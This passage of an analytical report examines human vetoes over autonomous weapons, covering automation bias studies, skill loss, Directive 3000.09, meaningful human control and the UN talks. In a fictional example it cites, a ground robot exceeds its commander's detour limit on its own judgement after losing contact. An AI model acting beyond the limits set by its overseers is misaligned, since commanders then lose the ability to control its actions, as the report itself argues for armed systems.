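An override that arrives in time can still be wrong. A squad leader may stop an autonomous gun from shooting a civilian with a broom, but she may also stop it from shooting a rifleman who then kills one of her soldiers. To judge whether her veto is worth having, an army must count both the gun's mistakes that she prevents and the mistakes she makes herself.

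### A thousand recommendations to fire

In a hypothetical example, a targeting system makes 1,000 recommendations to fire, and 50 of them are wrong. Soldiers check each one and veto 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations, but they also veto 95 of the 950 right ones.

Without the soldiers' veto, there would be 50 errors, all wrongful strikes. With it, 20 wrongful strikes still go ahead and 95 real targets escape, for a total of 115 errors. The soldiers more than double the number of errors while cutting wrongful strikes by 60%.

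The veto prevents 30 wrongful strikes but causes 95 missed targets, so it improves the result only if one wrongful strike is worse than about 3.2 missed targets (95/30). Most people would accept that tradeoff if the wrongful strikes would kill families and the missed targets were supply trucks that a drone could find again the next day. The choice is less obvious if each missed target is a rifleman shooting at the squad.

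The price also changes with the quality of the machine and with what the soldiers know:

| Invented case | Wrong recommendations stopped | Right recommendations stopped | Errors without and with the veto | Missed targets per wrongful strike prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 50, then 115 | 3.2 |
| More accurate machine | 6 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 10, then 103 | 16.5 |
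| Machine outside its operating limits | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 200, then 160 | 0.7 |
| Soldiers who know more than the machine | 45 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 50, then 24 | 0.4 |

In each of the first three cases, the soldiers stop 60% of the machine's wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones. Their veto becomes less useful as the machine improves, because they have fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to block. At those rates, the veto reduces the total number of errors only if the machine is wrong more than one time in seven.

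In the last case the machine is no worse than in the original example, but the soldiers have something like the neighbour's report about the family in the house. An override helps when people have information the machine lacks, or when one kind of error is far worse than the other. A soldier who sees only the picture the software has already analysed, and has less time to look at it, usually has little to add.

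The calculation reverses when a soldier unlocks a gun that the software has blocked. If a commander considers one wrongful strike as bad as ten missed targets, the soldier has to be right more than 10 times in 11 for these overrides to improve the overall result.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

The 20 wrongful strikes that the soldiers let through are cases of automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. On the same day, the same soldiers can also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. The 95 missed targets are cases of this.

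In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked for both errors in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten harder ones, with parts of the aircraft hidden and only 10 or 7 seconds for each. After answering, they usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers also said whether this adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their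 answer or change it.

The researchers measured the two errors in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, where the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
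| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate how prone both groups were to this mistake, because they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make it. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and people's knowledge and opinions of AI. On either measure, cadets made the mistake less than half as often as the public. But cadets made it only 20 times, so their true rate of following wrong advice could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

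The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to believe. About half of the advice was correct, so if cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of all rounds, they turned down nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The researchers probably counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the analysis included people whose first answer matched the AI's. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept the answer would then count as rejecting correct advice.

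Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but they still conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias among both cadets and civilians. The experiment doesn't give good grounds for that conclusion, or for the claim that the two groups are equally averse.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training helped, since all cadets learn about AI and military decision-making, but they say they cannot prove it. Another possible reason is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, and so had less need of advice. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. However, the cadets' advantage remained after the researchers took practice scores into account. Knowledge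 and experience of AI also did not predict who would make the error.

The better evidence for good judgement is that the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested. The public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. This is encouraging for armies because it suggests that soldiers may use information about a machine's operating limits if they receive it.

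The study has other limits. The cadets were students who volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, and most had not yet led soldiers. Chatbots also became widespread during the three years between the surveys. The researchers argue that the spread of chatbots doesn't matter much because nobody needs to understand AI to recognise an aircraft. That is reasonable for the first answer, but less so for the decision to accept an AI's advice.

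The experiment also tested only one half of automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong advice. It could not test the other half, the failure to act when no alert comes, because participants had to give an answer before they received any advice. Answering first may also have protected them from following bad advice. A squad leader who sees "rifle, 91%" before she has looked properly at the window has no first answer to defend.

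The experiment also did not reproduce the experience of working with a machine that is nearly always right. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The soldiers with the more accurate machine in the invented example might therefore catch fewer than 6 of its 10 errors. Even soldiers who notice an error may not override it. Defense One reports that researchers at Wharton, an American business school, found that people relied on a chatbot's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

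### The Vincennes

The best-known military case of people going against correct machine data is the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in and around the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew had a few minutes to decide whether it was an attacking fighter. They shot it down and killed all 290 people on board.

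According to the US Navy's investigation, the ship's Aegis combat system recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian code, but men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them. One of them had also picked up a military code, which probably came from another aircraft back at the airport. This is less clear-cut than Kahn and colleagues' summary, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

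Because the ship displayed altitude poorly, some of the crew probably failed to take in the correct data rather than considering and rejecting it. Trusting the computer more would not have helped a crew member who had misread its screen.

Crews should not always defer to their systems. The Patriot crews of 2003 deferred to theirs, with fatal results. Training soldiers to trust a machine more makes mistaken overrides less likely but mistaken deference more likely, and training them to trust it less does the reverse. They need to learn to recognise the situations in which the machine tends to be wrong.

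### When people and AI do worse together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT, pooled 106 experiments from outside the military, published between 2020 and mid-2023. The experiments compared people, AI and the two together in many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required choosing between options, which a soldier with a veto also has to do.

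When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the software 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the software 73% and the two together only 69%. Someone who is good at the task can usually tell when the software has made a mistake, but someone who is close to guessing can't, and will often overrule it when it is right.

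The meta-analysis covers earlier generations of software, so its comparison of what people and software each do better is now mostly of historical interest. If anything, people should have the advantage in fewer tasks as software improves, at least when both work from the same information.

Later medical research partly fits the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. AI support helped more in breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, doctors supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard method of two doctors reading each scan, and had 44% less reading to do. However, the trial did not compare the doctors with the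 AI alone, so it cannot show how much the doctors added.

Sánchez concludes that AI has helped doctors detect specific things in images but has not helped them with open-ended diagnosis, for which he found only one trial. Soldiers face a similar difference between recognising a tank in a photograph and working out why it is there. According to an article from the U.S. Army War College, operators can, at least in principle, check whether a machine has identified a vehicle correctly, but advice from generative AI on intelligence and planning is a different challenge. A soldier who overrides that kind of advice may never find out whether the override was right, which makes it hard to learn from the decision.

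These studies mostly measure overall performance, counting all errors equally. By that measure, the soldiers in the invented example made the result worse, since their veto raised the number of errors from 50 to 115. But an army that considers wrongful strikes much worse than other errors could reasonably keep the veto.

### Practice and skill loss

Soldiers can catch a machine's errors only if they can judge a target themselves. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people lose such skills when automation does the work. A US Air Force thesis by Justin Gates, summarised by Air University, uses the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as an example. The aircraft lost its airspeed data, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots were poorly prepared to fly by hand. Gates recommends more manual flying practice based on realistic scenarios.

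Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer, published an essay on AI in *Foreign Affairs* in August 2026. According to *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), a notice from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where she works, the essay examines how growing use of AI could affect human judgement and decision-making in the US military as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training. *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education* makes the stronger claim that skills in navigation, observation and decision-making under uncertainty decay when technology does these tasks for long periods, and that the skills then often fail under stress.

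The most relevant measurements come from colonoscopy, where doctors search live video for small growths and software marks possible ones. This task resembles watching a drone feed more than most office work does. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, 19 experienced doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else that changed during those months may explain the drop.

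A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could be chance. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The apparent gain over their starting rate disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so this part of the result is shaky. Given both studies, skill loss among experienced people is a real possibility but not firmly established.

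People who are still learning may have more to lose. Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes* (2026) describes three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, one group could use a chatbot for 12 fraction problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. Those who had used it got more of these three wrong, and skipped more, than people who had worked alone throughout. The session took about a quarter of an hour, so this is evidence about effort and habits more than about the loss of a skill built up over years. But a soldier whose link or software fails mid-task is in a comparable position, and giving up would be a serious problem there.

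How people use the AI seems to matter a great deal. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the damage in those experiments was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. It also reports that professional software engineers who learned a new tool with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. But in another trial, with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores, mainly among those who had used it to explain ideas. People in these studies chose how to use the AI, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

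### What to practise

Brode advised training with the automation both on and off. The experiments support this because a unit's results with the machine are a poor guide to what it can do without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help, so the AI may not have caused the gap, but their scores with AI still overstated what they could then do alone.

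Lessons about AI are probably not enough alone. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. A more direct method would be for instructors to plant wrong recommendations in exercises, without saying which ones they are, and count how many the soldiers stop. Instructors would also have to count the good recommendations that soldiers reject, because otherwise soldiers could get a perfect score by vetoing everything. The unit would then have its own figures to replace "30 of 50" and "95 of 950", and its commander could estimate what the unit loses through the veto.

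Ordinary units may not have time to learn when the software is likely to be wrong. This could take much longer than learning the controls, because a good system makes few mistakes for soldiers to learn from.

### Should elite soldiers judge better?

There are decent reasons to expect overrides by elite soldiers to improve the result. These soldiers have more training time and have usually shown in selection that they stay calm under pressure. They may also be better at the task itself, which made a large difference in Vaccaro's experiments. A sniper who has spent hundreds of hours watching windows will often know more than the software about how people behave in them.

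But most selection courses were not designed to test whether a candidate notices a machine's mistakes. Soldiers' confidence in their own judgement is useful in a raid, but it could make them too quick to overrule good advice. Evidence that seems to agree can also mislead elite soldiers, as it did Ramos and his Rangers in Afghanistan.

An army could make selection more relevant by adding a test in which candidates must judge targets first without software and then with software that is sometimes wrong. Some special forces already make candidates find their way alone with a map and compass. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, and looked at which of them reached elite contests that ban AI. Its results are consistent with the idea that these contests admit people who use AI to learn and exclude those who use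 it to avoid practising. Programming contests are very different from combat, but testing candidates without AI could have a similar effect on a selection course.

Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first direct evidence on automation bias in any military population. If they are right, nobody had tested elite soldiers for it by May 2026. They suggest repeating the experiment with sergeants, more senior officers and other branches of the armed forces, but do not mention special operations units. Air University lists the effects of closer ties between people and machines on special operations forces as an open research question, and none of the papers it summarises there appears to answer it with an experiment on those forces.

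The claim that elite soldiers make better supervisors of machines is a plausible guess until someone tests it experimentally. A fair test would give elite and ordinary soldiers the same training on the same system, since extra practice could otherwise explain any difference. It should also include cases where the soldier has to act without a prompt from the machine, which the West Point study left out.

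### A drone that warns the soldiers

Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, consider the reverse of a human override, in which a machine intervenes when soldiers are about to commit a crime.

Probasco and Jang use the example of the My Lai massacre of 16 March 1968, in which American soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley killed between 175 and 500 Vietnamese villagers, mostly old men, women and children. Hugh Thompson, a US Army helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air. He landed several times to help the villagers, argued with Calley and told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on the people he was trying to rescue. Probasco and Jang ask whether a drone overhead could one day do some of what Thompson did. They call it a "Thompson drone" and say it is not possible today, although drones already accompany infantry and companies advertise software that can tell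 unarmed civilians from fighters.

Probasco and Jang distinguish three roles. A drone that only films the village or relays radio messages is a tool. One that tells the soldiers these people appear to be civilians, and recommends that they stop firing, is a coach, because it weighs one goal against another and the soldiers can still ignore it. A drone that the soldiers cannot ignore, for example because it threatens to shoot, is an enforcer. Some drones would fall between these roles, such as one that reports an ignored warning to a higher headquarters. Probasco and Jang want commanders to think about which role they are choosing before they buy the equipment. They do not recommend giving machines more authority.

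A coach could help soldiers who have made an honest mistake. If the squad leader's soldiers are about to fire on the house and a drone behind it detects children in the yard, a warning gives them information they lacked. Such a coach would be similar to the warnings about contradictory feeds that Ramos wanted, and it is much easier to build than a machine that understands the law.

My Lai was different, because lack of information did not keep the killing going. Thompson told Calley that the people appeared to be civilians and that nobody had fired from the area, and Calley told him to mind his own business. A message from a drone would probably not have stopped Calley either, but it might have reached a soldier who was looking for a reason to stop, or a headquarters that could order the company to cease fire. Probasco and Jang accept that a coach might not be enough to prevent another massacre.

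An enforcer would have a veto over the soldiers and could make the same two kinds of error. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 decisions to shoot are criminal, and that the drone can lock the soldiers' weapons. If it stops 9 of the 10 crimes and wrongly blocks only 2% of the lawful shots, it will block about 200 lawful shots, or 22 for every crime it prevents. Some of those errors would leave a soldier with a locked rifle facing an armed enemy. A false warning that soldiers can dismiss in a second does much less harm, so an army that wants to try an enforcer should start with warnings, even though a man like Calley could dismiss those too.

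## What law and military policy require of human judgement

A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder in 1971, rejecting his defence that he had followed orders. The law of armed conflict places an attacker's duties on people, even when a machine fires the weapon. Most of these duties appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States never ratified, although it accepts the basic rules relevant here.

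### What an attacker must do

The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, they must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. They must also take precautions, such as doing everything feasible to check the target, choosing weapons and timing that spare civilians, and giving a warning where circumstances permit. If it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm will be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

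None of these rules requires a person to approve each shot. A commander can do much of the legal work before the vehicle reaches the village, but some of it may be left for the squad leader:

| Duty | What people can do beforehand | What someone may have to do at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Restrict the gun to an area with no known civilians | Recognise that the person has a broom, is wounded or is surrendering |
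| Proportionality | Estimate civilian harm and choose a machine gun over explosives | Think again on learning that a family is in the house |
| Precautions | Scout the village, warn residents and test the software in smoke | Take a second look if there is doubt and time |
| Cancellation | Provide a stop command and decide what the gun does without a link | Stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful |

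Autonomy makes the planning harder. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A commander cannot weigh the harm to a family against the value of a target without some idea of both. The usual answer is to limit the area, time and kinds of target until the estimate of harm and value holds for anything the weapon might hit.

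Cancelling an attack takes information, authority and a working way to stop it. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack covers only people with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. On that reading, the duty covers a squad leader with a stop button and a clear view, but not one whose link has failed. More then depends on the commander who deployed the weapon knowing that the link might fail. A poor display doesn't excuse that commander either, because the people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to check its targets.

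### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last rewrote it in January 2023. The directive requires developers to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how soldiers use the weapon.

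A person can exercise this judgement well before the weapon fires, for example by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target and then switching it on. The policy therefore does not require a person to approve every shot, or even to control the weapon constantly. People who authorise or operate the weapon must still follow the law of war, safety rules and their rules of engagement.

The Directive's other requirements are more specific:

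- Testers must check the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.
- Operators and commanders must have training that teaches them what the system can and cannot do.
- The controls must show the system's status clearly and give trained operators a clear procedure for switching its functions on and off.

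The requirement that the weapon stop by itself when it cannot stay within its limits may protect civilians better than an off switch, provided the software can detect that the weapon has exceeded those limits.

Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

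If the gun on the village vehicle needs the squad leader's approval for each target, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. If it fires unless she stops it, which might be a difference of one software setting, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Some of those are exempt too, such as guns that protect a base or a vehicle from incoming missiles and drones. But that exemption covers only weapons used against objects, so a gun meant to shoot riflemen would have to go through senior review.

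It is also unclear how broad a "specific target group" for a semi-autonomous weapon can be. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is doubtful that they are still attacking the group a person chose, and unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be held accountable for an unlawful strike.

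### Has the policy changed?

In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the Directive within 90 days and a new review every year. According to *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, the update should ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The deadline fell around the start of September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 one.

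Congress could set firmer limits, since a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but that approval does not make them law.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, argues that faster wars and enemy AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. It also says that relying only on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. The passage is in a chapter about the future, so it does not authorise anyone to use such a system now. The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

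The planned Autonomous Warfare Command does not change the Directive either, but it will put the review process under pressure because more systems will need testing in less time. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to Vincent. In the memo, the project's leaders define the command's mission in terms of speed, scale and cost, and say that the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation they want.

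The National Law Review reports that a Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational testing. Specialists might write better tests than anyone else, but a commander whose job is to field robots quickly would also have a reason to approve the machines.

Counter-drone weapons already have a faster review process. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth directed in September that lawyers should review them within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, and the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

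This is reasonable for a weapon that shoots down drones over a base under attack. The danger is in deciding what counts as the same use. Patriot was built for heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 its crews used it with many friendly aircraft overhead. Hegseth's memo does not cover ground robots with machine guns, and the Pentagon says the memo does not change the rules for operating counter-drone weapons.

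### Control or command

Many lawyers and campaigners want a stricter standard than the Pentagon's, which they call "meaningful human control". This phrase has no agreed definition either. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, list four elements that recur in the literature:

1. The operator has enough training and information to make sound decisions.
2. The operator has both the means and the time to intervene.
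3. The system is reliable and behaves predictably.
4. Someone is accountable at every stage from design to retirement.

The case for this standard is that a person can be in the loop without real influence. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, argue that the person must be able to understand the system, monitor it, step in and answer for the outcome. In January 2026, they also surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. Of six military uses of AI, fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. A survey cannot settle what the law should be, but governments that drop human control over killing would go against public opinion.

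Hepworth and colleagues think the standard is too demanding. An enemy can jam the link a supervisor depends on, and waiting for a person loses the speed that made the machine attractive. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, which extends mission command to robots. The commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine decides how to do the job. The philosopher Kate Devitt had introduced the term in 2023 with a somewhat different meaning. She wanted commanders to write instructions in advance, much as patients record the treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves.

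Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional UGV that has to take an unconscious soldier to surgery. It offers three routes. The commander chooses the partly covered one and orders the UGV to report any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour around it would add 7%. The UGV sends a request for guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander later approves the detour, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

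The detour was sensible, and stopping to wait for a signal might have killed the patient, but the UGV went beyond its limit when nobody could stop it. If an armed vehicle had left its permitted area because it had lost contact and determined that the mission required it, few commanders would have approved afterwards. Hepworth and colleagues' table of command principles, which draws on earlier work, marks mutual trust as not applicable to machines.

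Command therefore looks like a good model for evacuation and supply, where a limit can be relaxed without the machine attacking anyone. For a gun aimed at people, the duty to cancel an unlawful attack is a strong reason to keep someone able to intervene, or to use the gun only where commanders can rule out the presence of civilians. The two models also overlap, since both depend on testing, training and clear limits. Experts at the UN talks now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American emphasis on judgement with the campaigners' term, "control".

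### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

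The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. A group of government experts had already settled on elements of a possible agreement but had not decided whether it would be binding. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to start negotiating one. Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, so much of the week's discussion was held in private.

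Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reported that a draft from the last day proposed negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate how existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, with further rules possible later. The final deal, reached before dawn on 21 November, was looser. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

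Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia argues that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a political commitment without the force of a treaty, according to a Guardian report relayed by The Insider, a Russian news site. LB.ua reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol.

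China's position is less clear. In 2018 it backed a ban, but Hepworth and colleagues call its criteria for a banned weapon technologically and logically implausible. A French researcher quoted by The Straits Times describes its stance as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. That ban would cover the village gun that fires at people unless the squad leader stops it, but probably not the version that needs her approval. The Geneva deal forbids neither version. Unless states that want a treaty negotiate one elsewhere, armies will have to rely on existing law and their own policies until at least 2028.

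### Six robots and one wrongful strike

Suppose a sergeant supervises six armed robots that can fire unless she stops them. Two send alerts at the same time. While she checks one, the other shoots a farmer carrying a pipe. Her army had found in trials that one person could safely watch four robots, but her commander gave her six because the platoon was short of people. The afternoon was dusty, and the developer knew that dust made the software unreliable.

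The sergeant has probably not committed a war crime. International courts generally require intent, or in some cases recklessness, and she never saw the farmer. She might face discipline for negligence if she had ignored the alert or left her screen. If she had seen that he was unarmed and let the gun fire, she could face a murder charge.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist of technology, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and its makers. The Patriot officer of 2003 fits this description fairly well, since the Army board wanted to reprimand him for a launch that designers and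 commanders had made easy to trigger by mistake. The Tornado crew fits less well, because investigators cleared them of negligence.

One reply to Elish is that command responsibility already covers such cases. In a broad version of this argument, Hepworth and colleagues write that a chain of responsibility always exists because people always decide to deploy a weapon. They would judge the unit as a whole, including its training and controls, instead of asking only whether one operator could have pressed a button. The investigation would then include the staffing decision. But nobody can court-martial a unit, and if everyone shares the blame, each person's part may be too small to punish.

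Command responsibility in the strict legal sense is narrower. A commander is guilty if subordinates commit crimes that he knew about, or in many courts should have known about, and he failed to prevent or punish them. At the 1971 court-martial of Ernest Medina, Calley's company commander, the judge told the jury that it could convict Medina only if he had actually known of the killings, and the jury acquitted him. The doctrine also requires a crime by a subordinate. Since a robot cannot commit a crime and the sergeant did not commit one, the doctrine may not apply to her commander.

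The case against him is stronger if it rests on his own decisions. He assigned six robots when the trials supported only four, and he let the guns fire without approval. He may have failed to take feasible precautions, and his superiors could discipline him for that even if no court convicted him. If he had asked for more soldiers and been ordered to go ahead anyway, the same questions would apply to whoever gave the order.

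The developer's legal position depends on what it told the army. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from claims over faulty designs if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. A developer that hid the problem with dust would lose this protection. It might still escape a lawsuit, because American courts are reluctant to hear claims about combat. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Vincennes' Aegis system, and a federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992.

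The farmer's family may therefore find that nobody can be convicted or sued. If the strike broke the law of armed conflict, the state still owes compensation under international law, whoever was personally at fault, though a family usually cannot enforce this itself. An army that wants to treat its sergeants fairly could at least record, before each operation, who set the number of robots per supervisor, who approved letting them fire without authorisation, and what warnings the developer had given. Investigators could then look into other people besides the sergeant.

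## Whether fewer soldiers at risk makes force easier to use

Political leaders decide whether to send a unit into combat, and many critics of armed drones fear that they will do so more readily when machines go in first. Others think that leaders who rely on machines will not intimidate anyone, or that their enemies will find other ways to harm them.

### A model of the decision to attack

In a simple model, leaders attack when

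chance of success × value of the aim − expected cost > value of holding back

Holding back may mean negotiating, waiting or putting up with the situation. Leaders estimate all of these figures themselves, and if they misjudge them, they can start a war that was never worth fighting.

In a hypothetical example, ministers want to seize a border village that is worth 100 to them. They think an attack has a 60% chance of success and will bring losses equivalent to 50. The attack is worth 0.6 × 100 − 50 = 10, and holding back is worth 15, so they don't attack. Robots then reduce the expected losses to 35, which raises the value of the attack to 0.6 × 100 − 35 = 25. The ministers now attack, although the village and the dispute over it haven't changed.

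Whether robots make force easier to use depends on how many soldiers' lives they save. Suppose that soldiers' deaths, and the anger they would cause at home, make up 25 of the original 50, and that money, equipment and foreign sanctions make up the rest. Robots might cut the 25 to 5 but add 5 for wrecked machines, bringing the total to 35. If they saved fewer soldiers and cut the 25 only to 20, the total would still be 50 and the ministers would hold back.

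The defender can buy robots too. If these lower the attacker's chance of success to 45%, the attack is no longer worthwhile:

| Invented case | Chance of success | Expected cost | Value of attacking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has robots | 60% | 50 | 10 | Hold back |
| Only the attacker has robots | 60% | 35 | 25 | Attack |
| Both sides have robots | 45% | 35 | 10 | Hold back |
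| Only the defender has robots | 45% | 50 | −5 | Hold back |

With costs at 35, the ministers need a better than 50% chance of success. The defender's robots deter them less when the aim is small, because a 15-point fall in the chance of success lowers the expected value of an aim worth 100 by 15, but lowers that of an aim worth 20 by only 3. The value of the lives saved is the same for both aims. Cheap robots should therefore be most tempting for minor aims that leaders would never have risked soldiers for.

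The defender could also offer a deal. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) starts from a theory in which most wars end in some kind of settlement, so both sides would be better off agreeing to it before fighting. In the example, the defender could see that an attack is now worth 25 to the ministers and offer them a concession worth 30, such as shared use of the village's water. The ministers would then get a better deal because of the robots, without a fight.

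In the bargaining theory of war, wars happen mainly because the two sides disagree about who would win or how much each would endure, or because one side cannot trust the other to keep a deal after growing stronger. Robots could make both problems worse. An opponent may find it hard to judge new machines before they have fought, and a government with a temporary lead in robots has a reason to attack before its rival catches up.

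### Lower casualties and weaker restraint

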